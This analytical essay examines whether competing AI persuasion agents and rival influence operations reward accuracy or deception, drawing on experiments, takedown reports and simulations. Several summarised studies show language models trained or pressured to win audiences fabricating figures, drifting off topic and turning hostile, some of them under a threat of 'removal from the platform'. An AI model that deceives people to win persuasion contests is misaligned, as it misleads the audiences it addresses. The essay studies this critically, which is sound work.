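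Kunievsky defines polarization as an even split, which leaves out how people feel about those who disagree. A town divided equally over a bus lane counts as fully polarized even if nobody is angry. In the experiment on X, the algorithm changed people's views on policy but had no detectable effect on their hostility towards the other party. The definition also treats an 82% majority as cohesive even if a government manufactured it, in which case the majority would be weak evidence of what people would have thought independently.

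In Kunievsky's model, only the ruling elite can persuade anyone in a given period. Kunievsky justifies this assumption on the grounds that those in power have much more influence over public opinion than the opposition. That may fit a government that dominates the media, but opposing election campaigns send their messages at the same time. An opposition with its own agents could weaken a majority while the ruler was still building it, and the model doesn't show how much harder that would make a lock to achieve.

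The model also has no facts for the public to learn, so it can't show whether cheaper persuasion leaves people better informed. It also keeps k the same however many messages people receive, although people are less likely to read each message in a crowded inbox. If enough agents competed for the same readers, changing people's minds could become expensive again, and existing majorities would be safer than the price of a message suggests.

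## Does competing for an audience reward accuracy or deception?

The theorem that competing senders reveal everything assumes that nobody can lie. If senders can lie, an arms race informs the public only if accurate messages win more people than false ones. If false messages win more, a side that sticks to the facts loses audience to one that doesn't, and both have a reason to deceive. Experiments since 2025 suggest something in between, as people seem to respond to how much information an AI gives them, whether or not it is true.

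### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon's product descriptions, short campaign speeches based on biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. In all three tasks, El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

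GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and each character commented on both and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message most characters preferred and discarded the other. A second training method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, and used GPT-4o to check for misbehaviour. In the sales task, this meant deceptive claims of the kind US consumer law prohibits. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic not in the source. The main results follow, with the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

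| Simulated market | Gain from training | Relative rise in deception | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3% | +14.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | +4.9% | +22.3% | 5.7%, 7.0% |
| Social media | +7.5% | +188.6% | 1.7%, 4.8% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain in sales means the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The rises in deception are percentage increases from a low starting point. Even after the 188.6% increase, about 5% of posts contained an invented number.

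The first two rows also combine results from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive, and the Qwen model whose election disinformation rose by 22.3% gained only 2.4 points of the vote. Only the social media row has both figures from the same model.

The extra deception is too small to explain most of the gains. After training, about 1.3 more of every 100 speeches by that Qwen model contained an invented number. An average speech wins half the votes, so even if those extra speeches had won every vote, they would have added only about 0.6 points to the model's share. By the same calculation, extra deception accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained on social media. The rest could have come from livelier writing, kinds of exaggeration that the check missed, or populist language, which rose from 26.7% to 30.0% of the Qwen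 model's speeches.

Models that became more persuasive didn't always become more deceptive. Training made Llama's social media posts more popular, while the share containing invented numbers fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback and to 6.6% with rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, and deceptive marketing and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

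The original 20 characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, an odd stand-in for a voter. A more serious problem is that the characters saw only the two messages. They couldn't look anything up, remember who had misled them before, or hear a correction from a rival. When a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and a trained model's post gave the number as 80, they had no way to notice the discrepancy. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

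In a test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated result, so the training also made the pitches more appealing to humans. But the test covered only sales, and it doesn't show that people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

### What people respond to

The trials with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, published in *Science* in December 2025, come closer to answering that question because Hackenburg and colleagues measured both the AI models' accuracy and how far they moved opinion. Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence, in conversations averaging nine minutes. An AI with web search then rated 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It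 scored 81% of the claims above 50, which counted as accurate.

Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

But the extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

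Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the falsehoods themselves were persuasive by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. Across all conditions, though, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims but fewer inaccurate ones.

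According to The Good Men Project, David Rand, who worked on both this study and the *Nature* trials, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep making factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others. If he is right, competition could reduce accuracy even if neither side wanted to lie, because both would keep asking their agents for more claims.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. A voter would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, but also about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. She could end up better or worse informed, depending on how well she can tell which claims are accurate.

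Accuracy doesn't have to fall when developers train for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate successful conversations, which raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Facts don't always help a model persuade, either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, instructing GPT-5 to rely on evidence made it less persuasive.

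The *Nature* trials offer another test, because one side's chatbots were less accurate than the other's. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in three countries in which chatbots argued for candidates. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and that the chatbots were told to remain truthful. Another AI with web search scored the chatbots' accuracy from 0 to 100. To check that AI for political bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one.

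The table shows how much less accurate the right-leaning candidate's chatbot was than its rival. It also shows how much each chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for its candidate, compared with people who talked to the rival chatbot.

| Election | Accuracy gap (points) | Effect of left-leaning candidate's chatbot (points) | Effect of right-leaning candidate's chatbot (points) |
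|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 22.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | about 2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

The less accurate chatbot did worse at winning votes in the US and Poland, and slightly better in Canada, where the two were almost equally accurate. There is no sign that the pro-Trump chatbot's inaccuracy helped it. But the results don't show that accuracy wins votes either, because the differences between the effects are within the margin of error and one candidate may have been easier to defend.

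The gap probably didn't come from competition either. Twelve other models showed the same pattern, and in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand said the models may have absorbed it from their internet training text. When Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the two sides were about equally accurate, with a median accuracy score of 90.

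In Canada, telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence lowered their accuracy by 4.7 points on average. It also cut the rise in support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5 among people who talked to the chatbot arguing for him. A side whose agent makes vague assertions may therefore do worse than one whose agent uses evidence, even if some of that evidence is wrong.

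### When false claims are costly

AI systems persuade about equally well whether their claims are true or false, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If so, an agent has no reason to prefer false claims to true ones, but it also has no reason to avoid false claims once it runs out of true ones, unless someone might catch it.

Suppose each claim moves a voter by 0.3 points if she believes it, and a false claim loses its side 3 points if someone exposes it. One more false claim helps the side on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 9%, where the expected gain (0.3 × 0.91) and the expected loss (3 × 0.09) are both about 0.27 points.

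*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a similar choice in a game between two AI agents. In one version, a sender knows everything about a used car and describes it to a receiver, which has to estimate the car's true condition. The sender wants some features to look better than they are. The receiver can check half of the features, but each check reduces its payoff and the number of checks is limited. The sender is penalized if a check contradicts its description. Other versions involve job applications and insurance claims.

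Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair of agents, a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver. When claims were free to make and the receiver couldn't check them, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. In signal jamming, an audience corrects for the exaggeration it expects, but here the correction also made the receiver more likely to reject true claims.

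When the receiver could see the truth about every feature the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating and the receiver's estimates were most accurate. The sender began leaving out unfavourable features instead. This game had no rival sender to supply the omitted features.

Some senders did well without much fabrication. In the smaller games, GPT-5 mini fabricated about a fifth as much as Grok 4.1 Fast, and both averaged a payoff of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash fabricated about as much as Grok but averaged only 0.43. The best sender in those games, Kimi K2 Thinking, fabricated heavily, but it lost its lead in larger games, where receivers caught it more often.

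Receivers can also learn to check more efficiently. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast, now acting as the receiver, a summary of when the most successful receivers had checked. In the larger games, the summary cut its checking costs by 18.7% without making its judgements worse.

An audience's feedback can also restrain competitors. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, wrote persuasive essays over several rounds and could read one another's drafts. In the competitive version, each model was told in its prompt that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In another version, an AI judge gave all the models scores and advice after each round.

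| Version | Factual accuracy (0 to 1) | Drifted off topic | Boasting, hostility and similar behaviour (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| Competition | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| Competition with a fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The threat alone roughly halved factual accuracy, although nobody rewarded the models for lying. The fair judge restored some of that accuracy, even though it scored only comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty. Ma and colleagues think the judge's comments drew the models' attention back to the task.

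Adding a fair judge sometimes made the models less accurate. On difficult questions with a definite answer, competition reduced the share of correct answers from 24% to 20%, and adding the judge reduced it to 10%. The judge scored each answer on how accurate it seemed and how confident it was. Ma and colleagues suggest that this scoring pushed the models towards agreement and discouraged the guesses they needed to find the answer.

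Ma and colleagues also tried a biased judge that praised one favoured model whatever it wrote. The models became more flattering but less aggressive. When the models instead voted on which essay was worst, they boasted and attacked less overall, but in later rounds they increasingly criticised opponents to avoid being voted worst themselves. These models were only competing to write the best essay on a topic, so models defending opposite sides might behave worse.

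People can be biased judges too. When DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken beliefs about economic policy, the correction was 28% smaller among people who had read that the model was biased against their party. Most of the effect remained, so an accurate agent can still persuade a suspicious audience, but less effectively.

### How these conditions compare with real channels

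None of these experiments took place on a live feed, so applying their results to one is an inference. A feed that promotes whatever gets the most likes resembles El and Zou's simulation, because readers choose between posts without seeing the sources. A campaign that tests hundreds of advert variants and keeps the most popular does something close to rejection fine-tuning. Populist language and occasional invented details could spread this way without anyone asking for them.

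A public feed also lets people reply, which El and Zou's simulation did not. If one side's agent inflates a death toll, its rival can post the original article underneath. The two sides can check each other this way, but only if the people who saw the false figure also see the correction. Where most readers favour one side, they may act more like the biased judge, rewarding posts that flatter them and discounting corrections from opponents.

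Private political texts are closer to the game without checking, because rivals never see them and few voters will investigate a claim in a text. Short exchanges may make this worse, because the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' US trial became more accurate as a conversation went on. The pro-Trump chatbot was about 35 points less accurate than its rival in the first message, but only about 9 points less accurate by the fourth. Most people who answer a campaign text never reach a fourth message. But an agent that makes only two or three claims is less likely to run out of true ones.

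A comment docket is closer to the game with limited checking, because an official can ask for evidence and rival groups can read each other's submissions. A trade association that expects to deal with the same agency again has a reason to omit unfavorable facts rather than make up false ones, and its opponents can supply the facts it omits.

Checks deter false claims less effectively when there are more claims to check. Suppose an official has time to check 100 claims, chosen at random. If the docket contains 1,000 claims, each has a 10% chance of being checked, which is just enough to deter false claims in the earlier example. If rival agents increase the total to 10,000, the chance falls to 1%, and the penalty for a false claim would have to be about ten times as large to deter it.

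## What rival influence operations did when they met

In a takedown, a platform or AI company removes the accounts behind an influence operation, and it often publishes a report. These reports describe real operators on live feeds, which the laboratory experiments lacked, but nearly all of them cover one operation at a time. The clearest record of two rivals fighting each other dates from 2020, before advocacy agents were in use, and people did almost all of the operations' work by hand.

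### French and Russian trolls in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, Facebook announced it had removed three networks aimed at African countries for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are. Two of the networks had been competing for influence in the Central African Republic, a former French colony that was about to hold a presidential election. Facebook linked one to "individuals associated with French military". It linked the other to people who had worked with Russia's Internet Research Agency and to the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded both that agency and the Wagner mercenary group.

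Before removing the accounts, Facebook had shared them with the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat* (2020) reconstructs the fight. Neither Facebook nor Graphika attributed the French-linked network to the French government or army.

That network had begun work in Mali in 2018 and in the Central African Republic in early 2019, where it mostly praised French and European contributions to peace. On 30 October 2019, Facebook exposed several of Prigozhin's networks in Africa and removed most of the Russian-linked accounts that dealt with the Central African Republic. Within three weeks, the French-linked operators were posting almost entirely about Russian trolls.

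On 19 November they released a video, under the name Bangui Square, in which a caricature Russian in a fur hat pays for a news article. The next day they gave a fake account a photograph of the boxer Muhammad Ali and used the account to start a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". The group's first post warned that 2020 would bring a resurgence of false information.

A children's cartoon sponsored by Prigozhin's mining company seems to have particularly annoyed the people running the French-linked network. In it, hyenas raid a farm, a lion representing the Central African Republic fails to drive them off, and a bear from the far north comes to the lion's rescue. On 23 December the network released a cartoon of its own about a Russian called Tatiana, who works on the first cartoon without knowing where the Central African Republic is.

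Between January and March 2020, the Russian-linked operators created more than 40 new accounts and pages about the country. Both networks were now posting in the same Facebook groups and soon began trying to expose each other. On 28 January, a French-linked persona called Martin Kossipé accused a page of being run by Russian trolls. The persona cited the page's Russian phone number and showed that an account promoting the page had taken its profile picture from Getty Images, a photo agency. In October, a Russian-linked account used a reverse image search to attack a claim that Russia had shipped a billion dollars in cash to the country. Its screenshots included a Cyrillic timestamp, which hinted at where the account's operator came from.

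In May, a Russian-linked persona called Eric Humez published a story about a private message from Kossipé, a French-linked persona. Humez said Kossipé had invited him to join a team of pan-African journalists that listed only Russia as an enemy of Africa. He also named three accounts as French fakes, but only two belonged to the French-linked network. Graphika could not tell whether Kossipé had really approached Humez or, if so, whether the French-linked operators knew that Humez was a Russian-linked persona. The two networks also shared some of each other's posts, and at least four French-linked accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian-linked ones. Graphika found no clear reason for these interactions.

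The table shows the size of each network, including its work in other countries.

| | French-linked | Russian-linked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 63 |
| Facebook pages | 6 | 29 |
| Facebook groups | 9 | 7 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 |
| Largest following for a page or group about the Central African Republic | 34 | over 50,000 |
| Largest following for any page or group | 4,759 (Mali) | over 140,000 (southern Africa) |

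The French-linked network had more accounts but almost no audience in the country. Its operators reposted some items up to 31 times in local groups, yet the most popular Bangui Square video on YouTube had 151 views. In one group that both networks used, their posts typically got one like or none. Apart from the two sets of operators, few people seem to have engaged with the French-linked accounts.

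The Russian-linked network gained little of its larger following from the fight. Its most popular page about the country was devoted to President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, whose re-election it supported. The network relied on local people, some of whom probably didn't know whom they were working for. They posted mostly in fluent local French. The network also spent about $38,000 on Facebook and Instagram adverts. In one set of campaigns, promoted posts drew 5 to 20 times as much engagement as the same pages' average posts. Operators can inflate follower counts, so the figure of 50,000 may overstate how many people were reading.

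### What escalated and what didn't

Facebook's takedown of Russian-linked accounts in October 2019 seems to explain the growth on both sides better than the rivalry does. *More-Troll Kombat* concludes that the Russian-linked operators created new accounts in early 2020 to replace the ones Facebook had removed, not to answer the French-linked network. The French-linked operators stepped up their campaign when most of their rivals' accounts had just disappeared. These dates don't fit well with the contest models, in which each side sends more because its rival does.

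The two networks' conduct is better evidence of escalation, because they grew more alike the longer they fought. Both used stolen profile pictures, insulting cartoons, false accusations and doctored evidence. The Russian-linked pages posed as news outlets, and the French-linked groups posed as fact-checkers. The main remaining difference was that the French-linked accounts stayed out of the election, while the Russian-linked ones praised Touadéra and attacked his rival François Bozizé.

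Each operation correctly told readers that some of the other's accounts were fake, and sometimes showed how it knew. The optimistic models predict this, since each side gains by exposing the other's deceptions. But readers had no way to tell the true accusations from the false ones, which came from the same accounts and looked much the same.

In October 2020, French-linked accounts shared a photograph of Russian military doctors arriving in Kyrgyzstan that July to help with Covid-19, and claimed it showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. The operators had apparently flipped the picture and changed its colours to make the forgery harder to detect, and they posted it in their anti-fake-news group. Another French-linked account took a photograph of gold miners in Congo and added the silhouette of an armed white man watching over them.

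Both networks also accused people who belonged to neither. Russian-linked accounts repeatedly attacked Corbeau News, a local publication that criticized Russia and showed no sign of belonging to the French-linked network. In March 2020, one of the accounts posed as a former Corbeau News journalist and published a false confession. Genuine critics of either country therefore risked being mistaken for paid trolls.

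The side that claimed to be correcting falsehoods had more to lose from this. The French-linked operators had invented fact-checkers, so their rivals could truthfully accuse them of deception, as Humez did. A 2018 report from the French foreign and armed forces ministries had warned that clandestine operations against manipulators could, if exposed, "jeopardize the very credibility of the source". It recommended leaving most of the work to journalists, platforms and civil groups.

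Graphika also expects fakes on both sides to make the public more suspicious of online discussion. That fear is reasonable, but nobody surveyed people in the Central African Republic before and after the clash. A group with 34 members can't have done much damage directly. Exposing its founders may have done more, by giving people a reason to doubt genuine fact-checkers.

This was the only one of more than 100 Facebook takedowns since mid-2017 in which rival operations visibly fought each other. Graphika notes that Iranian, Egyptian and Russian operations had all targeted communities in Sudan or Syria and may have crossed paths there. Rivals may rarely engage with each other, or investigators may rarely notice when they do. Here, Facebook removed both networks on the same day and gave both sets of accounts to the same analysts, which made the fight much easier to see.

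### One operator on both sides

Sometimes one operation runs both sides of a clash. In May 2016, two Facebook pages called opposing rallies for the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to each. One page posed as a group of Texans who opposed the spread of Islam, the other as an association of American Muslims. The US Senate Intelligence Committee explained at a hearing in November 2017 that the Internet Research Agency ran both pages.

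The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Uncle Spam", OpenAI's nickname for an operation from China that used ChatGPT in a similar way. After a tip from Meta, OpenAI banned accounts that had generated comments both for and against US tariffs. The operators often produced material from different parts of US political debate in one session and posted it on X and Bluesky under invented names. They also generated a logo for a fictitious group of US veterans who opposed the government. OpenAI concluded that the operation probably aimed to exploit existing divisions rather than promote a particular view. Most of its posts on X got few or no likes.

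An operator who benefits from the quarrel itself has no interest in restraint, unlike two rival campaigns, which would both gain from a truce if they could enforce it. He could restart the exchange after both real sides had stopped, and an agreement between the two parties to an election wouldn't bind him.

He also has no reason to care whether the two sets of messages cancel out, and he can supply fake crowds on both sides to make a popular policy look closely contested. If each real side blames the other for the fakes, each may feel justified in using some of its own.

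The Russian-linked network in the Central African Republic supported Touadéra almost everywhere, but one of its pages backed a challenger, Anicet Georges Dologuélé. Graphika could not say what the page was for. It might have been an attempt to split the opposition or to gather information about Dologuélé's supporters.

### How much AI did in the operations of 2025 and 2026

In the Central African clash, the only known use of AI was to generate two faces for profile pictures. OpenAI's later reports show what operators did once they had chatbots. The three most useful, all published in 2026, are *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October).

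OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

| Operation and date of report | Main uses of ChatGPT | Work done without it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, both sides of US disputes (June 2025) | Comments, profile images, code to collect user data | Running fictitious personas | 2 |
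| China, US data centres and tariffs (June 2026) | Comments, cartoons, code, editing of work reports | Running the accounts | 1 |
| Russia, fake institute (August 2026) | Promotional posts, replies, logos | A website of mostly copied articles | Low 3 |
| Russia, Latin America (October 2026) | Internal reports, fake documents, audio scripts | Original research by local staff | 5 |
| Iran, fake journalists (October 2026) | Polishing articles, pitches to editors, comments | Placing articles under seven false names | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

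The operations that relied on short social media posts did worst. One of the two Chinese groups in the June 2026 report generated posts claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills and linked them to real news stories. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts drew little or no engagement.

The Russian operation in August was more elaborate. Its operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an index that rated countries' sovereignty in ways that favoured Russia. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, but OpenAI says its models did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three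 of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

The Russian operation in the October report spread much further, and people did most of its visible work. Its operators seem to have controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research group in Latin America, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently did genuine research in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

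In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, a fake recording appeared in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Another trick turned two groups against each other. The operators said they had emailed schools in Lima in the name of an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Stories about it appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

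The operators' own reports are a poor guide to their success, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI's rating is based on firmer evidence, such as press coverage, fact-checks and official denials. But a denial shows only that officials thought a rumour was spreading, not how many people believed it.

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant increase in any operation's audience because of its services. Two high ratings in October 2026 may reflect where the propaganda was published rather than any improvement that AI had made to it. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT both to generate batches of comments and to improve articles that it offered to editors. The comments attracted few likes or replies, while roughly a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of the articles, and one of those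 outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. With the same AI, the operators did much better when they got into publications that already had readers, and OpenAI found the same pattern across the 30 operations it had exposed in two and a half years.

The Russian-linked network in the Central African Republic had also done better than its rival with local writers and established pages. The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs connecting the Latin American operation to Politology, a reported successor to Prigozhin's influence network, although OpenAI did not formally attribute the operation to anyone.

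In all of these operations, people chose the targets, ran the accounts and asked ChatGPT for text in batches. None left the persuasion to an advocacy agent. One of the Chinese groups came closest to automation when it asked for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. OpenAI said the October cases resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

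But OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operator OpenAI had exposed later turned up in an operation exposed by Anthropic, a rival AI company. The June 2026 report adds that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open models, which operators can run on their own computers. No AI company would see those operators' conversations with the models, so a more automated operation could easily be missing from the record.

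OpenAI also has a stake in some of the disputes it reports on. Its June 2026 report covers opposition to the data centres its business needs and false claims that ChatGPT had exposed users' data. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that many Americans are sincerely concerned about electricity prices, but linking those concerns to China could make it easier to dismiss a real resident as a foreign troll, much as Corbeau News was accused by both a fake journalist and fake readers.

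There is also evidence of fakery on the other side of the AI debate. In April 2026, Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in Model Republic, described an email to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, from a reporter who seems not to exist. He represented a news site that apparently used AI to write its articles, some of which attacked critics of the AI industry. Johnston reported links between the site and Targeted Victory, a firm at the centre of OpenAI's political operation, and wrote that OpenAI's super PAC, a political fundraising committee, appeared to be funding the site. Nothing suggests that the Chinese accounts and this site ever engaged with each other, but readers following the AI debate could have seen both.

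### Accounts that attacked both candidates in Georgia

Some suspected operations in the 2026 midterms clearly targeted one side. 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported on videos that misused real people's names and photographs to spread disinformation about two Democratic Senate candidates.

The race for governor of Georgia was harder to interpret. On 2 November, the day before the election, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported findings from Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation. During some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classified as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and replying to the same conversations. Some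 posts attacked the Democratic candidate and others attacked the Republican.

The one-in-four figure is a peak, not an average, and it depends on Cyabra's classification. Posting at the same moment is weaker evidence than usual in a debate week, because thousands of real viewers react to the same remark as they hear it. Cyabra also sells this kind of analysis, and its chief marketing officer explained the findings to WSB-TV. He said the accounts look for angry conversations between real people and amplify them.

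Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates. Either two rival operations, as in the Central African Republic, or one operator who wanted a quarrel, as in Houston, could have produced this pattern. Some of the accounts may have belonged to people who post a lot. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told WSB-TV that AI lets operators send messages for pennies and that some only want to create division and uncertainty.

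A campaign that sees hundreds of suspicious accounts attacking its candidate will probably suspect its opponent, especially if nobody can name the real operator. The French-linked network created its fake fact-checkers within three weeks of Facebook's report on Prigozhin, which had correctly identified who was responsible. A report that identifies nobody could prompt both campaigns to retaliate against each other for something neither did.

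## What AI agents do when they argue with, recruit and counter one another

Bots on Wikipedia were undoing each other's edits long before software could argue. Volunteers run these simple programs to fix links, remove vandalism and tidy formatting. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined how often bots reverted, or undid, one another's edits. Between 2001 and 2010, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. Some pairs of bots continued reverting each other for years.

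Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and disagreed that the bots were fighting. They looked at what the edits did and found that most were routine upkeep. For example, if editors rename a page and later change the name back, one bot points old links at the new name and another bot later points them back, but neither is opposing the other. A long record of agents undoing each other's work is therefore weak evidence of an arms race unless researchers know what each agent was meant to do. In simulations they do know, because they set the agents' goals themselves.

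### Rival campaigns in front of one audience

Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025), in *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, set a Red agent that spreads misinformation against a Blue agent that debunks it. The two take turns sending messages to a network of 50 simulated people, each represented by a number between −1 (fully with Blue) and 1 (fully with Red). Twenty start on Blue's side, ten start on Red's, and the rest start neutral. A third AI model rates each message's strength based on its clarity, evidence, relevance and likely impact.

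Blue starts with 100 units of a resource and uses more of it on stronger messages. Red has no such limit, but people are more likely to reject its strongest claims. People also influence their neighbours in the network if their opinions differ by less than a set threshold. Qasmi and colleagues ran the game for 100 rounds with three pairings of small language models.

| Threshold | Blue's supporters at the end | Red's supporters at the end |
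|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% |

Blue finished ahead every time, but it had started with twice as many supporters as Red, and Red gained more. In further runs at the highest threshold, Blue sent very strong messages for the first 20 rounds. Its support peaked at 52%, compared with the usual 50%. It used up its resource so quickly that Qasmi and colleagues limited these runs to 50 rounds, and they warn that an early burst may weaken Blue later.

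At the highest threshold, nearly 90% of people ended up firmly on one side, which looks like evidence that rivalry polarises an audience. The paper's formula for how neighbours influence each other gives a reason for doubt. If Oₙ is one person's opinion, Oₘ is a neighbour's and μ is the threshold, the neighbour's new opinion is

Oₘ + μ(Oₘ − Oₙ).

With μ at 0.9, the printed formula moves a neighbour at 0.4 who meets someone at 0.2 to 0.58, further away from that person. Models of this kind normally move neighbours closer together. If the simulation used the formula as printed, people would have moved apart whatever the two agents wrote.

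Nasim's next simulation replaced the numbers with AI agents that read and write. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) gave each of 30 agents a character to play and four other agents to follow. In every round, each agent rewrote a short statement of its opinion after reading those four agents' statements and any campaign message sent to it. Two campaigns, one for a claim and one against it, could each deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds. Eight rounds without campaign messages followed. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the campaign messages, and another model scored the agents' statements from −1 to 1. Nasim and Fay did 992 runs covering eight claims, including many runs with only one campaign or none.

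On three contested claims, such as that remote work makes people less productive, the two campaigns pulled opinion in opposite directions. When both ran, average opinion ended up between where it landed under each campaign alone, or close to where it would have been with neither. This is the best evidence from simulations that rival AI campaigns cancel each other out.

On the other claims, opinion moved towards the evidence whichever campaign was running. For example, a campaign against the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths raised belief in that claim by 0.21. One reason is that Claude often argued against the position it was assigned. When Nasim and Fay told it to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97% of its messages argued the opposite, and 58% of the messages meant to dispute the vaccination claim supported it. A side that wants to spread a well-known falsehood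 may therefore need a more compliant model. This does little to slow the arms race, because several of the other models tested for persuasion argued for falsehoods when told to.

Opinions also became less varied, which the averages don't show. Even without campaigns, the variance of opinions fell by 29 to 45%, and campaigns reduced it further. In networks that began as two opposed communities, campaigns mainly brought them closer together. By contrast, Qasmi and colleagues' simulated people moved apart, so whether rivalry seems to divide an audience depends heavily on how researchers build that audience.

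Nasim and Fay also tested when each side should spend its budget, using the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. The side arguing for the claim gained 0.15 when it spent early and its rival spent late, but only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. That side does best when the two spend at different times, while its rival does best when they spend at the same time. No pair of fixed schedules is an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by switching. When Nasim and Fay repeated the test with simulated people represented only by numbers, both sides did best by spending late.

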